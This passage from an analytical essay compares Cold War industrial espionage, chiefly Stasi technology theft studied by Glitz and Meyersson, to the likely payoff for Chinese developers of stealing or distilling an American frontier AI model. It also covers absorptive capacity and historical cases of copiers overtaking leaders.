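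The loss of patents offset only part of the gain. Glitz and Meyersson calculated that if East Germany had stopped spying and done more of its own research instead, the extra research would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity. They put the benefits of spying at about 4.6 billion euros in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service had an operating budget of only some tens of millions of marks a year. They warn that these cost figures are unreliable.

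Erik Meyersson doubts that a country could use spying to get ahead. "It's a way to keep up," he said, according to OODA Loop. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader." ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) makes the similar point that covert efforts produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research.

A Chinese developer that stole an American model might cut back its own research, as East Germany did, or it might use the stolen model to do more. The East German data can't show which is more likely, because stolen documents could not do research themselves, as an AI model might.

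### Copying chips and computers

Computers and electronics are the closest match to AI in the Stasi's records. The Stasi spied on this industry more than any other, collecting more than 100,000 items about it. By 1970, East German engineers had acquired and copied more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360. By 1973, the state firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

Even so, the gap in this industry widened, according to Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 figures:

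| Computers and electronics | West German productivity as a multiple of East German |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 4.8 |
| 1989 | 5.2 |
| 1989, estimate without spying | 6.6 |

East Germany's gap with the leader would have widened more without spying, which prevented about three quarters of the proportional increase but did not narrow the gap.

Stolen chip technology could be slow to arrive. In November 1986, Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. The Stasi obtained a chip in June 1988 and the technology for making it that September, almost two years after the request. Its records describe the request as only partly met.

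The Soviet Union copied Western chips and computers too. Chris Miller's history *Chip War*, as recounted in AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes a Soviet bureaucrat handing engineers a smuggled chip from Texas and telling them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". Miller argues that this policy condemned the Soviet Union to second place. An exact copy cannot be better than the original, and by the time engineers had finished one, the Americans were usually working on something better.

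The Soviet record mixes the effects of copying with those of a planned economy and a Western trade embargo. Soviet industry might have lagged just as far behind if its engineers had designed their own chips. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends and that backward economies often struggle to fit stolen technology into their industries.

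Historians and economists also disagree about whether East Germany's spying succeeded. Kristie Macrakis, who studied the Stasi's files, concluded that the programme ultimately failed, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and stealing drew resources away from research. Glitz and Meyersson, who count the benefits across all industries, consider it a success, while Macrakis emphasises the failed attempt to lead in high technology. Both can be right, because spying can raise productivity in a country that never leads in technology.

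### Whether copiers can overtake

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave a similar reason for banning distillation. According to AI Under Heaven, which quotes a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he said copying Claude's abilities would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to "truly surpass". Another report said ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, so strategy may not have been the only reason. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality.

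Some followers have overtaken the leaders they copied. Glitz and Meyersson cite a historian's account of how the United States became the world's leading industrial power in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries by taking inventions from Europe. American spies in Britain sought both machines and the skilled workers who could run and maintain them.

Japanese firms gained from other people's technology without needing to steal it. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* compared Japanese and American firms and found that the Japanese firms tended to develop new products faster and more cheaply. But they seemed to have this advantage only when they built on technology from outside the firm. A follower that is better than the leader at turning borrowed ideas into products can win the market.

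In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China. Silk factories then appeared across the eastern Mediterranean, and China lost its monopoly, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets*. The silkworms could reproduce, and the eggs, like model weights, were the productive asset itself rather than instructions for making it. Losing the monopoly doesn't mean that the new producers overtook China.

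These cases are evidence that copying doesn't rule out overtaking. Copying alone isn't enough, though, because a follower that has caught up must then improve faster than the leader, which depends on its own research and resources. Chinese developers do original work, and AI Under Heaven credits DeepSeek with a more efficient way for models to handle attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to each other. But they have about a sixteenth of the leading American developers' compute, so they would find it hard to improve faster.

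AI Under Heaven describes one exception. It says that if Chinese developers could distil a model able to improve its own intelligence, China would never need to copy the United States again. Stealing such a model would have the same effect, though a thief short of chips could still fall behind after it stopped copying.

### Absorptive capacity

In 1989 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that research both produces new ideas and teaches a firm to recognise and use ideas from elsewhere, an ability they called absorptive capacity. This explains why firms pay for research that they could try to copy, because a firm that does no research of its own may not understand what it is copying.

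Mansfield described research as a "window" through which a firm or country can see what others are doing and respond quickly. He reported that countries that spend more on research in an industry tend to start making that industry's new products sooner, even when the products were invented abroad.

Glitz and Meyersson found evidence in the Stasi data that stolen information helped East Germany more where it was less far behind West Germany. They divided their observations into four groups by the size of the gap between the two countries. In the group with the smallest gap, each stolen item per million euros of output narrowed the gap about 12 times as much as in the group with the largest gap, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

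This suggests that developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which already train models close to the frontier, would make good use of a stolen American model, because their engineers would recognise most of what they found. A country without such developers would get much less out of the model at first, though the theft might save it more time in the end, as stolen centrifuge designs perhaps did for Pakistan.

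However, the East German industries closest to the West, such as food, petroleum and utilities, do not closely resemble AI because their technology changed slowly. Electronics changed fast, but East Germany was far behind in that industry. The data therefore contain little about followers like the leading Chinese AI developers, which are close behind in a fast-moving field.

Like tacit knowledge, absorptive capacity matters more for improving on a stolen model than for running it. A developer that let its own research shrink, as East German industries seem to have done, would gradually lose this capacity, so each later theft would be worth less to it.

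### From averages to one stolen model

Most of what the Stasi collected had little value. Its evaluators graded about 40 per cent of the items and rated only 2.8 per cent of those as very valuable. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that a very valuable item raised productivity over 70 times as much as the average item did. The grades are an imperfect guide, because items graded as low value seemed to help more than those graded in the middle. Still, the weights of a frontier model would surely be among the very valuable items, so we can infer almost nothing about the effect of stealing them from the average effect of a stolen item.

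The timescales also differ. Glitz and Meyersson measured changes over three years and found a smaller effect over one year. A gap of six or seven months could open and close several times in three years. They also acknowledge that planned economies, trade embargoes and older spying methods limit how far their results apply today, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. They think the results remain relevant to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia.

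The variation in Mansfield's figures is more useful than the average. Copying saved no money on one product in seven, and for many others the imitator took longer than the inventor. If a developer short of suitable chips stole a frontier model with an unfamiliar design, copying it could likewise save no money or take longer than the original development.

The benefit of a single theft is also much less predictable than that of a spying programme. The Stasi received about 8,600 items a year, and if the graded ones were typical, about 240 of them were very valuable, so the programme could succeed despite many failures. A thief of frontier models might get one or two files a year, and if it could not run one of them at useful scale, it might lose most of the months it had hoped to save.
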